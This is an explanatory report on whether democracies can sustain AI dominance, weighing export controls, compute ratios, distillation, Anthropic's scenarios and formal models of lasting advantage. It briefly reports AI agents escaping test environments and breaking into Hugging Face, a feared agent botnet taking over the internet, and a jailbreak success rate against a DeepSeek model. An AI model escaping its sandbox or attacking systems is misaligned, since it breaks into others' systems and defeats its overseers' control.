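# Whether AI dominance is a viable strategy for democracies

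## The question and the terms it turns on

As a strategy, AI dominance means deliberately holding a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) large enough to set terms for others. It is official policy in the United States. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Donald Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Others want democracies as a group to hold such a lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company behind the Claude models, argues for this lead over the Chinese Communist Party.

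Critics answer that any lead will narrow, and that democracies should use the time it gives them to build international institutions that will still work afterwards. Both sides need democracies to hold a lead for a while, but they disagree about how long it can last and whether democracies should use it to get further ahead or to reach an agreement.

### The technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a developer that matches last year's frontier model may still be behind the leader. Outsiders who compare only the models on general sale can also miss the most capable ones. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

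Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Running a model, called inference, uses compute every time someone gives it a task. A country could therefore have enough compute to train an excellent model but too little to use it in its hospitals, factories and ministries.

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. A laboratory whose methods get three times as much out of each chip has the same effective compute as one with the old methods and three times the chips. Experts disagree about whether better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic argues that better methods multiply compute but cannot replace it, because researchers find them by running experiments, which require chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter limits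 on China's chip supply, so its view needs checking against other evidence.

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries. Until late 2026, the American controls covered shipping chips but largely not renting them. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted processor could still pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on one. Lawyers call this remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the customer uses the chips' computing power without receiving any hardware, software or technology.

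Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, whether that model is the developer's own or a competitor's. Developers routinely distill their own large models to make small ones that behave like them. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's models. Anthropic accuses laboratories in China of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and calls this a "distillation attack".

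An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Its developer cannot withdraw it after release, and users can remove its safeguards. The White House lists encouraging open-weight AI among its steps towards winning the AI race, but this is in tension with a strategy of dominance because rivals can use the models too.

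Diffusion and adoption are easily confused. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who had it first to others, as when a laboratory in Hangzhou learns to build what a laboratory in San Francisco built last year. Adoption is the use of AI across an economy, government or armed force, as when Chinese ports and insurers start using what the Hangzhou laboratory built. Diffusion shrinks a lead in capability, while adoption determines how much wealth or power anyone gets from the capability they have. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

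Political usage does not clearly separate diffusion from adoption. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, shows officials around Trump using "diffusion" for the export of American chips, software and standards. It also uses the word for China's AI+ Initiative, a programme for spreading AI through industry, which this report would call adoption. The Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Rule", however, restricted chip exports.

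### The strategic terms

Containment means policies meant to hold back a rival's AI capability. The other way to keep a lead is to develop one's own AI faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the name "entente strategy" to a plan that uses both, in which a coalition of democracies secures an AI lead and then offers others benefits for joining. Amodei credited the idea to a draft from RAND, an American research institute.

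A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. This is a much stronger condition than dominance. A dominant government might set the world's technical standards for a decade and get good terms in trade talks without being able to force anything on a nuclear-armed opponent. Many of the bolder claims on both sides of the debate depend on the stronger condition, so it matters which one a writer means. Anthropic, for one, rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest to continue.

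A durable institution is a standing international arrangement that has members, rules and some way to check compliance, and that still works after the balance of power shifts. The last condition is the hardest to meet. An arrangement that holds only while one member can punish the rest depends on that member's lead and will end when the lead is lost.

### Three measures of a lead

People who say the United States is ahead may mean any of three quantities. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The time lag is how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The score gap is the difference between their scores on a given test at one date.

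Two people learning Spanish show how these can differ. Ana studies ten hours a week and Ben studies two, a ratio of five to one. But Ben copies Ana's notes and skips the exercises she found useless, and at his present pace he will reach her current level in six months. On this week's vocabulary quiz, she scores 95 and he scores 91. When they both try to read a novel, she follows most of it while he gives up on the second page. The gap is wider on the novel because the quiz was too easy to show how much more Spanish Ana knows.

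The time lag can be calculated from the compute ratio in one idealised case. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, that both sides' effective compute grows by the same factor *g* each year, and that neither side copies the other. If the leader starts with *R* times the follower's effective compute, the follower needs log *R* / log *g* years to reach the leader's present level. With a ratio of ten, the lag is twelve months if effective compute grows tenfold each year, and more than three years if it only doubles. A large advantage in chips can therefore mean only a short lag when the whole field moves fast, even without copying, although each month of lag then represents more progress.

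Published figures mix these measures. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, and also puts American models "at least several months ahead". These figures measure different things, so both could be right. Estimates of the compute ratio also vary. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, gives the United States about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China 15 percent, a ratio of about five to one.

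### The actors

In the United States, the government writes the rules and private companies build the models. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation, and compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The companies disagree about export controls. Anthropic asks for stricter ones, while Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, long called them misguided. Companies and the government also disagree at times. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were still using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

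No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia designs its processors in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Samsung, in South Korea, produces memory and other chips. Much of the factories' machinery comes from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China can therefore get around American controls on chipmaking tools wherever the Dutch and Japanese governments decline to match them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that a bill before Congress, the Match Act, would press these allies to restrict both sales and maintenance of such tools for China. The bill suggests that the allies have not already agreed to these restrictions.

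China has the only other group of well-funded laboratories near the frontier, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, and Huawei makes the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips. Segal writes that the Communist Party firmly controls the relationship between state and firms, though their interests sometimes differ. It is less clear whether Beijing has the same goal as Washington. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative never mentions artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work, but that several Chinese chief executives say they are pursuing it.

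Some states sit between the two, neither leading nor wanting to follow. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers, each hoping for an advantage in some part of the supply chain that would make it less dependent on Washington and Beijing. Japan and South Korea are therefore both indispensable allies and countries that want more independence. Other states matter for the data centres they host. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

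Brazil and Indonesia are two of the world's largest democracies, but that does not give them access to the technology. "The democracies" are not a single actor. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. For now, a democratic lead in AI is a lead held by a few American companies under American law. Allies such as France and South Korea share in it on terms that the US government and those companies set and can change.

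### From the first chip controls to the end of 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration issued the first broad American controls on advanced chips for China. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, announced licence requirements for high-end computing chips, parts bound for Chinese supercomputers and equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It cited concerns about military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Six days later, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), officials gave a broader reason, tying the rules to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". American policy has since had two distinct aims, keeping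 certain goods from the Chinese military and keeping a general lead. The Bureau tightened the rules a year later.

Amodei published his entente essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024. The physicist Max Tegmark replied with *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

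The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, kept the goal of dominance but changed part of the method. The White House still wanted stronger export controls, but also wanted other countries to buy American technology and hoped to turn the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have every reason to build its own. The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a chip one tier below the best, to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Within four years, Washington had pursued dominance both by withholding chips from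 China and by selling chips to it.

Diplomacy with China picked up in the same year. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't indicate how advanced a system the talks concern. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended export controls to remote access. Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping for the third time that year, by the count in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). They met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by the American account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use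 AI. That agreement falls well short of a durable institution, and according to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains it.

Attention in Washington then moved back to chips. On 30 November Nvidia reversed its position and accepted limits on the types and quantities of chips it exports. The next day its co-founder Jensen Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* recounts. In early December lawmakers of both parties were trying to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill, including one to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The strategy needs American policy to stay steady for years, but so far that policy has changed direction about once a year.

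### What the evidence has to answer

Whether dominance is a workable strategy depends on four questions, and a favorable answer to one does not settle the next. For example, democracies may gain a real lead but be unable to keep it, and even a lasting lead may not benefit them.

1. Does a lead exist? The answer may differ between chips, models and adoption, and between the three measures.
2. Can it be kept? That depends on how fast the field grows, on how well export controls work, and on how much reaches followers through smuggling, rented chips, distillation, open weights and their own research.
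3. Can its holder turn it into something lasting before it narrows? Negotiating and building an institution may take longer than the lead lasts, and the other side has to prefer signing now to waiting until it has caught up.
4. At what risk? A rival who fears permanent inferiority may react dangerously, and developers in a hurry may skip safety work. Giving up the lead has dangers as well, if an authoritarian government takes it over.

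## The case for keeping democracies ahead

Much of the detailed argument for a democratic lead comes from Amodei and his company, Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain from the limits it seeks on Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company is currently winning the commercial race at home and preparing to sell shares to the public.

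### The argument in six premises

1. AI will shift military and political power. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with 10 million of its 100 million AI workers planning military strategy, another 10 million working on drone manufacture, and so on. He thinks that an army three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic gives a more concrete example in Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have turned it on American infrastructure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the wider claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy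 and logistics drop out of the account. His doubt carries most weight against short leads, and Amodei's comparison assumes a gap of three years.

2. Whoever builds the most advanced AI first shapes its rules. Anthropic argues that the political system in which developers create the technology will influence how safe it is and whose interests it serves. The best evidence is what the first developer can do with early access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Firefox then fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. A developer that published the model's weights would have armed attackers on the same day. But in the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, authoritarian governments shape the rules with models that are slightly weaker than American ones, and cheaper. If that can happen, building the best model first does not settle who sets the rules.

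3. Authoritarian rulers could automate repression. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that AI would remove this limit. A government could read all electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with it and have drones follow them. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. This is a good reason to fear authoritarian AI, but a weaker reason to want a lead, because a government can repress its own citizens with models a year behind the best. Amodei concedes that even under a balance of power each state could still do so. Keeping chips from Beijing might limit the scale of repression, but an American lead would not stop it by itself.

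4. Compute is the scarce input, and democracies control it. In Anthropic's view, talent, data and algorithms are irrelevant without enough chips, and companies in democracies make the best ones. Leading Chinese laboratories also name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. Amodei adds a claim about timing. He thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. The controls would then have to hold only for that period. If powerful AI takes longer, China has time to build the chip industry it lacks.

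5. A compute lead compounds. If better methods come from experiments on chips, as Anthropic argues, a lead in chips can grow into a lead in methods too. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, the leader may pull further ahead, which Amodei calls a "runaway advantage". Whether the mathematics supports him is a matter for formal models. The premise also needs the leader's discoveries to stay at home. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* holds that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. In that case, the leader's research helps both sides.

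6. A large lead deters rivals, allows caution and improves bargaining. Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage to discourage aggression, although strategists also warn that a rival who fears falling behind may strike early. It expects Beijing to concede more on AI safety and trade when it is well behind. And it fears that in a close race companies would skip tests and governments would put off regulation.

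The evidence for the claim about caution is mixed. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get past safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, but they don't show that a lead makes American laboratories careful. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. American companies were months ahead of China at the time, but they were also racing each other, and a lead over China does not remove that pressure.

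### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI, roughly its "country of geniuses", to have arrived by 2028, and its paper describes two versions of that year.

In the first scenario, the American government has tightened controls on chips and chipmaking machines, hindered smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a major new capability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and more countries join the American side because it has better technology.

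In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres run older chips and second-tier models, but they win customers in poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

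The second scenario is much closer to the present. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Anthropic's better scenario therefore needs a lead roughly two to four times as long as today's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. They do this by distilling American models, reusing methods that American laboratories have already proven, and reading what American researchers publish. No export rule can stop all of this, and even stopping all of it would bring the lead only just inside Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would need another 10 or 11 months, probably from a wider gap in chips.

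In both scenarios, the outcome also depends almost entirely on American policy. Anthropic does not describe a 2028 in which China catches up despite tighter American controls, or one in which it retaliates against them. Fear of retaliation already affects American decisions. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes an administration trying to hold China back without provoking new limits on rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones. The scenarios therefore show what Anthropic wants and fears, but give little indication of how likely its policies are to work.

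### Three aims behind one word

People who call for AI dominance may want supremacy that lasts, a period of safety in which to do other work, or a large share of the world market. These aims require different leads and sometimes opposite policies.

#### Lasting supremacy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the clearest statement of the ambition to stay ahead for good. Under its entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, increase its AI capability quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it (the carrot), somewhat as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become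 isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

Amodei says the coalition's initial advantage might be "even just a temporary one". He hopes democracies could turn it into a lasting one and reach an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The plan is weakest when China, the last and strongest adversary, has to decide whether to accept the coalition's terms, because it has nuclear weapons and could refuse. In his 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, but he acknowledges that neither may be feasible. If neither is, the coalition could be far richer and better armed than China and still be unable to make it accept the terms.

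His later version, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, looks more like an institution. Members would share chips freely, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally every country would eventually join. But outsiders would have to accept the founders' standards, and the coalition would still withhold chips from adversaries.

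President Trump's version is shorter. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

#### A lead to use as time

The more modest aim is to hold a lead for a while and use it for safety work and negotiation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should slow the growth of capabilities, which Amodei calls pacing. He thinks that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could let researchers greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

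The length of a country's lead in AI limits how long it can delay development before a rival catches up. Suppose American laboratories are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and both have been advancing at the same pace. If the Americans slow to half that pace and the Chinese do not slow down, China catches up after two years. The Americans will have taken two years to make one year's progress, which gives them twelve extra months for safety work, the same length as the lead they gave up. Stopping completely for twelve months would have the same effect.

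Amodei wants democracies to slow down by a year or two, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. That lead is about six months, so democracies would fall behind unless they widened it first or China slowed down too. David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", which is an argument against slowing down at all.

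A slowdown might set democracies back less than this, partly because Chinese laboratories depend in part on new American models, so some delays would slow them too. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies test each model for six more months before releasing it. If distillation and similar methods give China about six months of progress, the delay would deprive its laboratories of about six months' worth of new material.

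Parrack's reason is that America's advantage in compute is much larger than its lead in models. He estimates that America has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so he estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. American developers could therefore give up some of their lead to work on safety and security, and still match China's pace with part of their chips. His argument fails if China can steal the models or the methods behind them, and he warns that frontier laboratories are not on course to withstand a hostile state. He would use some of the time gained to improve their security.

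If democracies want a lead so that they can afterwards slow down, they also need to decide how large it must be before they do. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and got no clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Without a number, officials can always find a reason to widen the lead further before slowing down, and in practice the limited aim becomes the pursuit of supremacy. Anthropic's paper has the same ambiguity. The stated goal is a "near-term lead", but the paper's better scenario ends with a lead that keeps growing.

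#### Market share

The AI Action Plan calls for other countries to buy American technology, which gives dominance a commercial aim as well. Success in this sense means selling the technology and having buyers come to depend on it, so selling to China can count as a gain, as it did for those who defended the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips.

Amodei thinks selling H200 chips to China defeats the aim of keeping democracies ahead. He compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He doesn't object to exports in general, and Anthropic wants the administration to promote American AI abroad because it fears the influence Beijing would gain from Chinese data centres in other countries. The dispute is over whether to sell to China, and Beijing has partly settled it for now. According to NDTV, it has avoided the H200 to develop its own chips.

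#### What happens if the lead narrows

A strategy of lasting supremacy fails if democracies lose their lead, because keeping the lead is its aim. Amodei's coalition could survive in some form, since members might still value common safety rules and mutual defence. But once China could make enough good chips of its own, the coalition could no longer press it to join by withholding chips.

If democracies use the time that a lead in AI gives them, their strategy does not fail when the lead narrows. Researchers would still know what they had learned about making models safe, and laboratories would still have better security. An agreement with China would also survive if China had reasons to keep it that did not depend on being behind. The strategy would fail if the lead disappeared while democracies were still trying to enlarge it.

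Market share depends least on having the best models. In Anthropic's worse scenario, Chinese companies win customers with second-tier models, and American companies could keep theirs the same way. But Anthropic also observes that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier models, even though the leading Chinese laboratories are only months behind. Even a large market share would not secure the benefits claimed in the six premises, since American companies could sell most of the world's AI while Beijing used its own models to automate repression.

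### The objection that nobody will control the result

Tegmark objects that the entente is a race towards systems nobody can control. If he is right, it matters little which side builds them first, because neither could control them. Bauschard sees a contradiction in the case for dominance. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh a country's factories, energy and alliances, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

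A common reply is that someone will build such systems anyway, so the more careful side should build them first. Tegmark has since described a camp within AI safety that applies this reasoning to itself. The reply is convincing only if the rival is close behind and would continue alone. That is less certain when the rival relies on the leader's models and chips.

Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark's position. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale up quickly. By September 2026 he was calling on developers to slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. AI systems had also begun to help build their successors, and he wrote that this "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He proposes placing outside evaluators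 inside each company, then seeking coordination among democracies, and finally with authoritarian governments.

This change weakens the claim that a compute lead compounds, because that claim relies heavily on AI speeding up AI research, which Amodei now wants to restrain. The coalition can either restrain it and have its lead grow more slowly or not at all, or take the risk that Tegmark warns about. This problem most affects the aim of lasting supremacy, which requires systems strong enough to intimidate every rival. Companies can sell chips and present-day models without building such systems.

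### Power inside the leading democracies

Even if developers can control the systems, someone has to control the developers and the government that uses their work. Amodei lists the groups he fears might misuse powerful AI to seize power, and puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that the old safeguards depend on needing many people to cooperate. A president who wants to use the army against citizens needs thousands of soldiers to obey, but a handful of people might be able to operate an army of drones. Amodei also lists AI companies, and admits that this is awkward for him to say as the head of one.

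He proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people. He considers fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder cases because democracies may need both to defend themselves, so he asks for close oversight rather than a ban. The American constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places, and AI could use those recordings to infer each citizen's loyalties. He would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to close such gaps in existing law.

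*Policy on the AI Exponential* makes some of these limits more specific. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and senior human overseers, perhaps through an "off switch" held by judges or a legal review panel. Domestic police could not use them. The government could no longer get around privacy law by buying citizens' data from companies for bulk analysis. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own.

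These proposals address part of the concern, but they restrain a government only if it accepts them, and Anthropic also sells to the government it wants to restrain. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* cites Anthropic's defence contract, worth up to $200 million, and its partnership with Palantir, a data company whose tools help American immigration officers track down migrants. According to the article, this doesn't fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines, but his products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

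Amodei argues for taking the risk because he sees no other way to counter autocracies that have the same tools, and an autocracy that led in AI would face fewer restraints than a democracy. That is a good reason to prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, but a weaker reason to prefer it to an arrangement in which several powers can check one another. A government with an overwhelming lead has no foreign equal to restrain it, so only domestic limits would remain, and for now some of them depend on companies being willing to refuse. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk suggests that refusing can hurt a company. Putting the limits into law would protect them better, but Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough in his view for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses.

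## Formal models: when a compute advantage lasts and when it fades

The case for dominance depends on the claims that a country with more chips stays ahead and that being ahead in AI makes it easier to get further ahead. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of both claims. Many of the inputs are rough guesses, but the models show what would have to be true for a compute advantage to last.

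### Cheaper training helps both sides

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that correctly labels 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more calculations per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer of them. In simplified notation, performance is *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), where hardware *h* turns an investment *i* into calculations and algorithms *a* turn the calculations into performance. Both *h* and *a* improve over time.

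Falling costs let more developers reach a given level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A company that could not afford to train a certain model two years ago may be able to train its equal today. But the original model's developer can also use the cheaper methods to train a better model for the same money, which is called the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had earlier described the same two effects for algorithms that learn from less data.

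Suppose that the ability to find serious flaws in software appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A developer with a huge budget gets there first, a company with a moderate budget some time later, and an individual last. By then the biggest spender has newer abilities that neither of the others has. Each capability spreads, but the same developer is always first to the next one. Chinese models can therefore match last year's American models while this year's American models are still ahead.

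Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and some of the changes favour the leader. Large investors have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They also now keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023.

A ceiling on useful performance favours the follower. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them no longer brings a useful improvement. Even then, the leader may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient or because it can produce more cheaply. In a direct contest such as high-speed trading, a tiny advantage can also bring most of the reward.

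The curves in this model are sketches, with no estimate of how steep they are. They explain why a lead can survive falling costs, but they don't show whether the gap eventually closes.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether a compute advantage lasts depends on how one measures performance. They compare two developers who start with the same effective compute, *C*₀. The first spends the same amount every year and gains only from better chips and algorithms, which everyone shares. After *t* years it has *a*ᵗ*C*₀. The second gets the same improvements and also raises its spending exponentially, so it has *b*ᵗ*C*₀, where *b* > *a* > 1. The ratio of their compute, (*b*/*a*)ᵗ, grows without limit.

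Now take any measure of performance *P* that never falls as compute rises, and look at the difference between the two developers:

*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call the measure a meek metric, after the meek who inherit the earth, if this difference always shrinks to zero in the long run, and a mighty metric if it does not. Chinese laboratories are not meek in the sense of having a fixed budget, but the mathematics only requires that the follower's effective compute keep growing, and more slowly than the leader's.

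Every metric with an upper limit is meek. On a test scored out of 100, for example, both developers approach the same highest achievable score. The leader gets close to it first and then has almost nothing left to gain, while the follower keeps improving, so the gap between their scores shrinks however large the compute ratio has become.

For metrics without an upper limit, the boundary between a compute advantage that lasts and one that fades lies at log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute.

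1. Taking the logarithm of each side's compute gives *t* log *b* + log *C*₀ for the leader and *t* log *a* + log *C*₀ for the follower. These still move apart, but the first divided by the second settles at log *b* / log *a*.
2. Taking the logarithm again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference, log(log *b* / log *a*). On a metric that grows exactly like log log *C*, the leader therefore keeps a small, permanent advantage.

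An unbounded metric that grows more slowly than log log *C* is meek, and one that grows at least as fast is mighty, provided its growth is reasonably regular. Very few useful metrics grow more slowly than log log *C*, which, with base-10 logarithms, equals 1 when *C* is 10¹⁰ and does not reach 2 until *C* is 10¹⁰⁰. In practice, whether a metric is meek or mighty therefore usually depends on whether it has a ceiling.

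Whether a compute advantage lasts can depend on what users want from the same model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible. Her success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so she will eventually see little difference between the leader's model and the follower's. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with tolerable reliability. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer can continue to see a difference between the two models.

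Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. The first engineer would call them nearly equal, because they are less than one point apart on a test of single steps. The second would find the more accurate model ten times as useful, because it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps, while the other has the same chance with about 69.

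Chess has gone through both stages. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer no longer helps against humans. More compute can still make a chess program stronger against other programs.

For AI dominance, whether a compute advantage lasts depends on which uses of AI have a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Most of the harm may come from a model being able to do this at all, so the danger remains even if someone else has a better model. Automated repression probably has a similar ceiling, since a government that can already read every message and identify every dissenter gains little from a stronger model. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls only delay a rival in uses like these. Other capabilities have no obvious ceiling, such as how many targets an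 attacker can hit or how quickly it adapts to a defender. A rival with less compute could stay behind permanently in these areas.

The result describes the long run, and a government may care more about the next five years. Gaps on meek metrics first widen and then close. At the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer on a fixed budget advances at about 0.55 times the frontier's pace, so it takes about 22 months to make the progress the frontier makes in 12.

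The model assumes that better algorithms reach everyone, so secrecy could slow convergence further, although it would still come as long as some progress remained shared. But the compute gap itself may narrow if the leader's revenue doesn't grow fast enough to pay for exponential growth in spending.

The model does not cover winner-takes-all rewards. If a government contract always goes to the best system, the leader wins every time, even when its system is only negligibly better. Some military contests may work the same way, and there a gap that has almost closed on every test could still decide the outcome.

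### From a compute ratio to a time lag

The formula for the time lag given earlier assumed that both sides' effective compute grows equally fast. If it doesn't, the rate that matters is the follower's, because it is the follower that has to cover the distance:

time lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth of the follower's effective compute)

where "ln" is the natural logarithm. The examples that follow are illustrative and do not forecast anything.

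Anthropic cites a figure of 11 for the ratio of American to Chinese compute under tighter controls. At that ratio, if the follower's effective compute grows fourfold each year, it needs ln 11 / ln 4 = 1.73 years, or about 21 months, to reach the leader's present level. If it grows tenfold each year, it needs 12.5 months.

Recent growth may have been even faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three to ten each year. Together, these imply that effective compute grows between 12-fold and 50-fold a year. At a ratio of 11, a follower that kept up these rates would be only seven to twelve months behind. Anthropic's better scenario, with a lead of 12 to 24 months, would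 therefore require either controls that also slow China's growth or a ratio much larger than 11.

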